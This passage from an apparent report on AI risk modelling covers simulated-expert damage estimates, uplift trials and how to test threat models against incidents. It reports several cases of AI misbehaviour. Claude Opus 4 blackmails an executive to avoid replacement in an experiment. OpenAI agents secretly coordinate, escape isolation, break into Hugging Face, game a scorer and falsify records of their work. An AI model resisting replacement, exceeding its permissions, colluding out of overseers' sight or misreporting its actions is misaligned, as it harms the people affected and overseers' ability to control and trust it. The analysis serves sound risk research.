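This matters to the regulator who set a limit of $100 million of added damage a year. After the $40 million baseline is subtracted, the added damage is $77 million based on the best guesses, which is below the limit, and $103 million based on the simulation's mean, which is above it. There is a 41% chance that the true figure exceeds the limit. Multiplying everyone's best guesses can understate the expected damage even when each guess is reasonable.

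The simulation also assumed that the three factors vary independently. They might instead all depend on how useful the AI system turns out to be, and so rise and fall together. Damage would then be $40 million a quarter of the time, $117 million half of the time and $450 million a quarter of the time, with a mean of $181 million.

SaferAI's simulations work in the same way but with continuous ranges. From each expert's answers, the modellers fit a distribution, which is a curve showing how much credence each possible value gets. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, which cannot go below 0 or above 1. For quantities, such as the number of groups, they use the PERT distribution. It has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, and its mean is

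μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

In each run, the simulation takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert. An expert who expects many more attacks may also expect more of them to succeed, and mixing answers from different experts would lose that connection. But the method does not link the number of groups to the success rate within one expert's answers, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that criminals would probably make more attempts if attacks succeeded more often.

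The resulting spread describes uncertainty about the average yearly damage, but leaves out how much the damage might vary by chance from year to year. The methodology paper warns that the total is probably too low when a few rare disasters cause much of the harm, and recommends modelling those disasters separately.

### Results for the nine scenarios

With the AI systems of late 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven scenarios and fell in two.

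| Attackers | Target | Attack | Estimated damage with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An amateur | Small and mid-sized firms | Redirecting payments | Higher (the largest increase) |
| One to three criminals | Small and mid-sized organisations | Stealing data for extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Small and mid-sized firms | Stealing passwords to sell | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Banks and internet companies | Overloading a service | Higher |
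| About ten professionals | Small and mid-sized firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Large firms | Ransomware | Lower |
| A highly capable institution | Regional power company | Sabotage | Higher |
| A highly capable institution | Large power company | Sabotage | Higher |
| A leading state's top unit | Weapons manufacturer | Espionage | Lower |

The simulated experts attributed the two decreases to the possibility that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues suspect that the method also contributed, because the simulated experts sometimes gave a much narrower range than the baseline. Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $15 million. The PERT formula gives a mean of $4 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value but narrows the range to $1 million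 to $3 million, the mean falls to $2 million. The estimated damage has halved, although nobody has suggested that AI makes an attack less harmful. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI protects anyone. The same effect lowered individual factors in three of the other scenarios, so some of the increases may be too small.

The modellers also worked out how much each factor contributed to the change. The factors multiply, so the modellers compared the logarithms of the ratios, which add up. In the ransomware example, the logarithm of 1.3 is 0.26 and that of 1.5 is 0.41, so the extra groups account for 24% of the change, and the extra attempts and the higher success rate for 38% each. No single factor was the largest contributor in all nine models, and the number of attempts per group was never the largest. The simulated experts' reasons were that more attacks would attract more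 police attention and that groups lack the infrastructure for them.

AI raised the chance of success in every scenario except data theft and espionage, and the number of attacks grew most for payment fraud and data theft. When the modellers broke down the chance of success by tactic, five tactics had the most influence: getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, moving through the network and doing the final damage. But there was no consistent pattern, and in some scenarios the estimated chance of getting in fell.

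They included small and large targets for ransomware and sabotage to see whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware, because the number of groups attacking small firms increased while the number attacking large ones barely changed. The results for power companies were mixed. Attackers increasingly chose the large ones, but successful attacks increased less there than at the small ones.

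The modellers re-estimated every scenario for an AI system that could solve even the hardest benchmark tasks, and the estimated total damage was higher again. In almost every scenario, the spread of estimates widened as AI became more capable, which makes sense because the experts were judging systems nobody had seen. No single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty, so better data on ransom payments alone would not make the totals much more certain.

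Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They think the models can still help with comparisons, such as which risk to address first.

### How human and simulated experts differed

Even comparisons need care, because eight of the nine models depend on simulated experts. Ransomware against small firms is the only scenario with estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the simulated one.

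The human estimates were also more lopsided. Their mean lay above the middle half of the results, which happens when a minority of very high values pulls it up. A reader who sees only the mean may mistake it for the experts' typical view.

The simulated experts differed from human experts mainly on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the size of the damage. This could change the ranking of the scenarios, because the underestimate would not be proportionally the same for each one. A scenario in which AI mostly brings in more attackers could rank lower than human experts would put it, while one in which AI mostly helps attacks succeed would be less affected.

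### Newer AI systems

The cyber study's estimates for current AI describe the systems of October 2025. Scores on Cybench had been rising fast. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic gave it later that year. The modellers had no BountyBench results for the newest systems, so they thought they had probably underestimated the uplift.

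A benchmark is saturated when AI systems solve nearly all of it, and after that it can't measure further improvement. A risk model that relies on a saturated benchmark would give the same estimate for every later system, however much more capable that system was. The method therefore requires benchmarks that are still hard. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues described saturation as a growing problem for AI benchmarks in general.

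The simulated experts' reasons also help us judge how far AI has advanced. For the attack on a large power company, they consistently wrote that the AI of 2025 could not give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits (ways of using a software flaw to break in). They thought a system that could solve all the benchmark tasks probably could do so in the real world. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. This suggests that the estimates for saturated benchmarks are now a better guide than those for the AI of 2025, although one break-in at a software company doesn't show that AI could black out a region.

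### Objections to the figures

A figure such as $117 million looks more exact than the guesses behind it. One remedy is to report a rough range instead. In the ransomware simulation, "probably between $50 million and $250 million" covers seven-eighths of the results and summarizes them more fairly than any single figure.

SaferAI replies that numbers help people find exactly where they disagree, and that numbers can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, something in the model needs correcting, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is much harder to refute. This is a good defence for harms that happen often. Insurers would notice a tenfold rise in ransomware claims within a year or so, though they might struggle to say how much of it was due to AI. The defence is much weaker for a catastrophe that would not be expected in most years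 even if the estimate were right.

Jackson and colleagues point out that using simulated experts is circular, because the estimates of AI risk then come from AI. They add that more capable systems may recognise a risk assessment and bias their answers. The simulated experts gave lower estimates than people did, which is what we would see if an AI system were playing down the danger. But there are more ordinary explanations. The reasons given with the estimates often stressed that skill at hacking puzzles may not carry over to real attacks, and some of the human experts were just as cautious. Nobody can say whether the people or the simulated experts were closer, because the true values are unknown.

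The practical reason to use simulated experts is that human experts are scarce, as the 34 who did not take part show. SaferAI tested its simulated experts before relying on them. Their estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, changed sensibly when the researchers varied the attackers' skill or the victims' defences, and closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. These results show that the answers are consistent, which is necessary for accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. A cautious modeller could use simulated experts to find the few factors that most affect the total, and then ask human experts about those.

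*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a more basic objection. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics. Forecasters of human extinction by AI have no comparable record or theory, so they have to rely on judgement. Nobody can measure how good that judgement is, because no forecaster has a track record of predicting extinctions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving such a judgement as a percentage makes it look more rigorous than it is.

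This argument also applies to SaferAI's method. Fitting curves to nine people's judgements and running a simulation shows what those people believe and how much they disagree, but not whether they are right. Murray and colleagues concede that two methods can agree and both be wrong. However, the argument is weaker for cybercrime than for extinction. In a real version of the ransomware example, a modeller could take much of the $40 million baseline from records, and only the factor of 2.9 would depend entirely on judgement. Loss of control has no such baseline, as the methodology paper notes, so nearly all of the estimate must come from judgement.

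A defender of probabilities can answer that governments have to decide anyway. A government that does nothing about extinction risk is acting as if the risk were low enough to ignore, and stating a probability at least lets others question that assumption. This justifies stating a probability, but not trusting it very far. Carlsmith's estimate of existential catastrophe moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. An estimate that unstable shouldn't determine how many billions a government spends, but Carlsmith can still use it to express disagreement with someone who puts the risk at one in a million.

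### When a rough estimate is enough

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* offers a ten-level scale as an alternative to exact figures. Its bands span orders of magnitude and cover both severity and likelihood. Placing a scenario on the scale takes much less work than a Delphi study, and the result doesn't look more certain than it is.

A rough estimate is also enough when a better one probably wouldn't change the decision. Suppose a measure costs $2 million a year and prevents a tenth of the damage that AI adds in the ransomware example. It pays for itself if the added damage is above $20 million, as it is in about nine in ten simulated results, so a more precise estimate isn't worth a month of nine experts' time. Bands are enough to compare two risks that differ by a factor of a hundred, even if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three.

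Bands don't work well near a limit. Suppose one band runs from $10 million to $100 million and the next from $100 million to $1 billion. In the ransomware example, multiplying the best guesses gives added damage of $77 million, which falls in the lower band, but the mean is $103 million, which falls in the upper band. Two assessors could therefore agree on every input and still choose different bands. The regulator then needs the whole distribution, including the 41% chance that the damage exceeds the limit, and a rule for how large a chance is acceptable.

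Several rough models can also be more useful than one detailed model. Jackson and colleagues suggest borrowing from weather forecasters, who combine the results of different models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models have no record of predictions to base such weights on, so for now modellers can only compare the results. If models with different assumptions give similar results, that is some reason for confidence. If one gives $20 million and another $2 billion, the modellers should find out which assumption causes the difference before anyone relies on either figure.

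## Testing the links of a threat model

Nobody can check a risk model of an unprecedented catastrophe against past cases, and waiting for the catastrophe would defeat the model's purpose, which is to help prevent it. Jackson and colleagues report that their workshop of specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic modelling and governance did not resolve this problem. The participants rated validation among the least developed parts of AI risk modelling.

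Researchers can partly test a threat model by testing it one piece at a time. Nobody can safely test whether AI will cause a pandemic, but researchers can test whether a beginner with an AI system does better in a laboratory than a beginner without one. A path to harm needs all of its steps, so one step that fails its test can rule out the whole path. But every step may pass while the model is still wrong, because its defences fail together or because the harm comes by a path nobody listed.

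The modeller should write down a prediction before seeing the result. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a trial's data with the model's estimate before adding the data to the model. A modeller who skips the comparison updates the model without testing it.

### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks are the cheapest tests to run, but they provide the weakest evidence. A score shows at most that a capability exists. Jackson and colleagues point out that even this is open to doubt, because developers may train for a benchmark or leave out unflattering results, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

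Even an honest score describes what a model can do alone, whereas a misuse scenario depends on what a person can do with it. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. On that test, the Virology Capabilities Test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI assistance scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices may have scored lower than the latest models partly because they had older ones, but much of the information a model can provide apparently never reaches the person using it.

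A medical trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), found an even larger loss. Large language models (LLMs) working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted this failure. A modeller who used 94.9% as the chance that an assisted person identifies the right condition would overestimate it by a factor of almost three.

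### Realistic tasks

Researchers can test a scenario more realistically by giving an AI agent a whole task and checking whether the product works. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three kinds of biological work that also require software skills, including writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent beat the median expert on all three. In three physical experiments, a robot running scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences. These results are better evidence than a quiz score because the experiments could have failed even if the scripts looked right. They also show that one step, assembling DNA, need not depend on a person's manual skill if the person has a robot.

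For cyberattacks, the UK AI Security Institute builds ranges, imitation computer networks that an agent can attack without harming anyone. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring the network to taking it over, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

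A long task tests something that separate puzzles can't, which is whether an agent can keep going when any mistake may end the attempt. Suppose an agent has a 96% chance of success at each step and the steps are independent. It would finish all 32 only 27% of the time:

0.96³² ≈ 0.27

Unlike a real firm's network, the range has no defenders who respond, lacks the usual security software and does not penalise an agent for setting off alarms. The result is good evidence that AI can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network, but it does not test the night-time monitoring in the ransomware example or the AI provider's ability to close accounts. Three successes in ten attempts are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. For both reasons, a modeller should not use 30% as the share of real attacks that succeed.

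### Novices with and without AI

Neither kind of test measures uplift, because neither compares people who have AI with people who don't. Jackson and colleagues expect incident records to become less useful for measuring uplift too, because unassisted attacks will be hard to find for a baseline as criminals adopt AI in ways that outsiders can't see. Controlled trials with recruited participants may then be the only way to estimate uplift.

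Language models can give novices a large uplift on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices up to 13 hours to work on biology problems. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

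*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the same question in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Nobody taught the participants to use the equipment, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

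The researchers decided in advance that the main measure would be completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

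After the trial, the researchers pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. The participants with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 stages the researchers monitored. These findings suggest a modest benefit, but they deserve less weight than the main measure because researchers who choose an analysis after a trial have more chances to find an effect.

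In forecasts made for the study, specialists and superforecasters expected 27% of the people with AI and 12% of the others to complete the core tasks. That would have been about 21 people with AI, but only four succeeded, which is strong evidence that the forecasters overestimated what novices could do with AI. The trial is much weaker evidence against their forecast that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, because that figure is inside the interval for the main measure (0.24 to 2.62).

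The trial also doesn't refute the claim that inexperienced people can do such work. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is a weak defence. Five people in the internet-only group completed the core tasks, and over half the group succeeded at growing cells. But about 93% of the group did not finish the core tasks, even though the laboratory was fully equipped and the tasks were simplified. Someone acting alone would also have to obtain the materials and set up the laboratory.

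A modeller must also check that the participants resemble the actor in the scenario. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the laboratory trial with the computer-based one, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A scenario about a disgruntled graduate student therefore needs a different trial from a scenario about a novice.

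A large uplift at the laboratory stage would raise the overall risk by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Presumably they expected much of the risk to come from accidents and from people who need no help.

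### Bad advice or unpractised hands

The trial's result has at least two possible explanations, which lead to different forecasts. The participants may have lacked tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice. Or the models may have given them wrong advice, in which case newer models could make a big difference even if people's skills don't improve.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined participants' conversations and notebooks for a task that began with a purely computational step, choosing the materials and method. The original analysis had recorded 56 people with models as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones, and then used those. Only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded at the task. That is 21% of the 56, which had seemed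 to point to poor practical skills, but 41% of the 29 who were using the right materials and method.

This is good evidence that advice was part of the problem, and it matches what the trial's co-author Joe Torres told Hindustan Times, that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". But the 41% may be too high as an estimate for everyone, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so the 2025 trial probably understates what current models can do for a novice. Nobody knows by how much, because a correct answer helps only if the novice asks for it and follows it.

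A newer trial does little to settle this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes how novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's own model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Nobody carried out the plans. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the sample was small and included a significant outlier, so the trial is weak evidence that uplift is absent. Comparing two models is a sensible way to judge whether releasing one of them adds to the danger, but it doesn't show how much more either model helps novices than the internet alone. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. For now, the 2025 trial appears to be the only large one in a physical laboratory.

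### Demonstrations of deception

For loss of control, the system's own tendency to act against people is the link that most needs testing. Researchers usually study it by creating situations where bad behaviour would be useful to the model. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put models in charge of email at an invented company. The messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs.

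Such a result refutes the claim that a trained model would never do this. It doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situation to leave few other options. If someone tries a hundred situations and publishes the most alarming one, readers can infer almost nothing from its rate about the other ninety-nine. In a risk model, the demonstration justifies setting the tendency above zero, but not at 96%.

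Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what would count as language. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in some of the work on AI. They want AI researchers to state explicit hypotheses, use proper control conditions, and be more careful with words such as "wants" and "pretends". By this standard, a researcher who thinks a model blackmails people to avoid replacement should remove only the threat of replacement and see whether the blackmail stops.

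The immediate harm to the executive is the same whether the model wants to survive or is continuing a story in which blackmail seems the natural next event. But the explanation affects how we should expect the model to behave in other settings. A model with a general tendency to resist replacement may misbehave even in a dull office, where one that was only completing a dramatic story may behave well.

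Defenders can also point to a variant of the experiment in which Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model was playing along with an obvious fiction. It also suggests that tests may understate bad behaviour if models can recognise them. But the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so something else in those runs could explain both the conclusion and the blackmail.

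The critics' main demands are about method, and researchers can meet them and still worry about the risk. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, but researchers need controls and a varied sample of ordinary situations to show why it happens or how common it is.

### Changing one input

Trials are expensive, so a modeller has to decide which link to test first. Sensitivity analysis helps with this. The modeller changes one input, keeps the others fixed and sees how far the result moves. In the latest version of the ransomware example, 130 groups each make 15 attempts a year, and a successful attack costs $2 million. The baseline damage is $40 million. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the added damage is

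130 × 15 × s × $2 million − $40 million

This gives $77 million at the best guess of 3%, $38 million at 2%, and $155 million at 5%. The regulator's limit of $100 million of added damage corresponds to a success rate of about 3.6%. A trial would therefore help the regulator a lot if it could distinguish 3% from 5%, but not if it could only distinguish 1% from 20%.

The same calculation for the number of groups, over its range of 100 to 180, gives $50 million to $122 million. The success rate produces a wider spread, so better evidence about it is worth more, if it costs the same. Jackson and colleagues add that an input's inaccuracy matters less when a large change in that input barely affects the result. They also suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. If they do, the model is at least coherent, though it may still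 be wrong.

Changing one input at a time does not account for several rising together. Five inputs form 10 pairs that could be connected, and ten inputs form 45. This is one reason Jackson and colleagues favour models with few inputs. Sensitivity analysis also cannot reveal a path that the model leaves out.

### A register of assumptions

A model can also become wrong after it has passed its tests, because attackers, defenders and AI systems change. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording each assumption with its evidence and how confident the modellers are in it. It is also useful to record a trigger, meaning an event that would overturn the assumption. In the invented register below for the ransomware example, each numerical trigger is the value at which added damage would reach $100 million if nothing else changed.

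| Assumption | Evidence and confidence | Event that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| 130 groups are active | Expert judgement, low | Police count more than 155 |
| Each makes 15 attempts a year | Expert judgement, low | Security firms record 18 or more |
| 3% of attempts succeed | One small trial, medium | A larger trial points to 3.6% or more |
| A successful attack costs $2 million | Insurance claims, high | The average claim passes $2.6 million |
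| The AI provider can close criminals' accounts | The provider's records, medium | An equally capable model becomes free to download |

The trigger for the cost of an attack is unrelated to what AI can do. A higher cost raises the damage both with and without AI, and so also raises the difference between them. The last assumption is not quantified, but it may matter most, because a freely available model would remove one of the four defences and could change every other row.

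The modellers should recalculate the total whenever any input changes, because the damage can grow even when no single input reaches its trigger. If there were 145 groups making 17 attempts each, neither figure would reach its trigger, but the added damage would be about $108 million. Because the estimate would otherwise only go up, the register should also include developments that reduce the risk, such as insurers refusing to cover firms that have never tested their backups.

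Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a threat model, but they generally preferred updating it when the evidence changes to relying only on a fixed schedule. A much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack would be a reason to update at once. Someone with access to the right records has to watch for these events. In this example, the police, security firms, insurers and the AI provider each hold part of the evidence, so a regulator that can't see the provider's records might not learn that criminals had changed their methods until the insurance claims arrived.

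## Checking threat models against incidents and past forecasts

A trial tests one link of a threat model under conditions researchers chose, while an incident can test several links at once, including some that nobody would be allowed to test on purpose. But nobody controls the conditions of an incident, and the people who hold the evidence may publish only part of it. Old forecasts are useful because forecasters committed to them before knowing the result.

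### Reading an incident link by link

To check a scenario against an incident, a reader should first write down the scenario's links, ideally before learning the details of the incident, because afterwards it is easy to invent a scenario that fits. The reader then marks each link as confirmed, contradicted or untouched. "Confirmed" means only that the link can occur, since one event is weak evidence of how often it does.

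If an incident doesn't test a link in a threat model, that link's probability should stay the same. Worried readers tend to wrongly treat the link as confirmed because the earlier ones were, and sceptical readers tend to wrongly treat it as contradicted because no disaster followed.

The reader should note which conditions of a test were artificial, such as safeguards that the developer turned off, and check whether the scenario assumes the same conditions.

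### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

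Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the flag without breaking into anything. They continued the attack because they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

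The table applies the procedure to a simple loss-of-control scenario, in which agents abandon their task, combine, break into outside systems unnoticed and keep their access when people try to stop them.

| Link | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do something harmful that nobody asked for | Confirmed | About 700 attacked an outside company |
| Agents that should be separate cooperate | Confirmed | Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group |
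| They get past the developer's isolation | Confirmed | OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand |
| Every copy that has the chance joins in | Contradicted | Some agents read the messages and refused on ethical grounds |
| They deceive the people in charge | Mostly untouched | They tried to fool the scorer, but seldom seemed to have people in mind |
| The victim fails to notice | Contradicted | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days before OpenAI's own alert |
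| They survive an attempt to stop them | Untouched | OpenAI stopped the runs, and its summary mentions no resistance |

Deception is the hardest link to assess. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained false records of what an agent had done, all of them on a small scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That is reassuring about the agents' aims, but a person who reads a falsified transcript is misled even if the agent meant to fool only a scoring program.

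If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 90,000, the 700 agents that took part were between about 1% and 4% of all the agents. They were 58% of the 1,200 that used the message board. A modeller who wants to estimate how likely an agent is to take part when it has both the opportunity and the company of others should start from the higher figure, because the lower one also depends on how likely an agent is to find the board. Neither figure describes the products on sale, since most of the activity came from an unusually persistent internal model.

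### Poor security, cheating and loss of control

There is a good case that the incident was mainly a failure of ordinary care. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI ran these tests without its product safeguards or the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software.

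Training explains much of the rest. A training run that contributed to the internal model rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this reading, the behaviour had a mundane cause that ordinary remedies should fix.

These remedies may look better in hindsight than they would have at the time. OpenAI's claim is about its current monitors, and the hundredfold drop appeared in a test it designed after the incident. If that reduction applied proportionally to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain, and only one agent set up the main message board. The reduction might not be proportional, though, because seven agents would have had far fewer partners.

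The cheating does not count against loss-of-control models, because they do not require hostile agents. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that seek power because it is useful for some other purpose. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. One agent recognised that an action was unauthorised and paused, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The agents sought access as a means to a score, which is the pattern loss-of-control models predict.

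The two readings have different implications for future systems. If agents behaved this way because training rewarded cheating, developers can correct it, and OpenAI says it now rewards models that report a broken task or stop safely. If any hard goal tends to produce the same search for access, correcting one kind of reward will help much less. A developer could test this by giving the retrained models new kinds of impossible task and counting how many stop. Until someone does, the evidence supports both readings of the July incident. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

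The accounts disagree about what drove the agents' behavior, which affects the choice of remedy. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver, whereas METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Locking away the answers would address only the cause OpenAI names.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. This makes it harder to blame the July attack on something peculiar to OpenAI. But Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, so the case is weak evidence that a model can get past working isolation. The breaches went back to April, so Anthropic was slow either to notice them or to report them.

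### Attacks on banks in October and November 2026

The best-documented case of criminals using AI agents against banks is in South Korea. The security firm CrowdStrike traced an attacker's servers and recovered records of sessions with AI tools, including an open-source agent for security testing and Anthropic's Claude Code, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026). The attacker's identity is less well established than the use of AI. CrowdStrike had only "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, and a man who answered the telephone number in its report said he knew nothing about it.

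Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike described the attacker as relatively unskilled. When Moon (2026) asked him, in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, what AI had enabled the attacker to do, he answered, "All of it," and added that the attacks succeeded because the systems had no security. Regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130, including a lack of round-the-clock monitoring (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

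For the ransomware example, this makes it more plausible that a night-time alarm would go unread. It also suggests that attackers may need less skill than the example's moderately skilled groups have, and that a modeller should add a less skilled actor. It doesn't give a figure for uplift, because nobody knows how far the same person would have got against such weak systems with older tools.

The number of AI attacks is also uncertain. In mid-October regulators counted 16 firms hit by "suspected" AI-agent attacks and were still investigating whether one group was responsible. The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026) reports 40 data-leak incidents at 37 firms by 5 November, with about 1 billion won ($745,000) stolen. This later figure is a count of data leaks, not of attacks linked to AI.

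Evidence from other countries is weaker. The security company Straiker reported that a criminal group had used AI agents against more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* (Business Today) cautions that these were targets, not confirmed breaches, and that nobody has independently verified the findings for all of them. The Indian government's cybersecurity agency warned of AI-assisted attacks that trigger unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) describes activity that may not be an attack, since customers may have given some of the agents access themselves.

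People directed the AI systems in the Korean and Latin American cases, so both cases are evidence about misuse but not about any of the steps in a loss-of-control scenario.

### What incident records leave out

The people who know most about an incident usually decide how much of it others may examine. METR and Redwood's investigators took no payment, but OpenAI asked them to cover only the days from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The inquiry did not cover the earlier message boards in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could also redact private information. The investigators write that the possibility of deterring developers from inviting outsiders again affected some of their judgement calls in drafting the report, though they stand by their conclusions.

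According to The Decoder, METR wants a fuller investigation to establish, among other things, whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. The answers would help assess the links in the threat model that the July incident did not test.

Some incidents become public late, and others may never become public. Australia complained that OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of a national health portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks*. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but an intrusion that the victim missed would not appear in any record unless the developer found the evidence and chose to report it.

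Incident reports can miss an attacker's use of AI or claim it where there was none. CrowdStrike could show that the Korean attacker used AI because it recovered the session records, but a more careful criminal might leave none. A bank that has neglected its software updates may prefer to blame a breach on a frightening new technology, and a security company that sells protection against AI attacks can gain customers by reporting such attacks.

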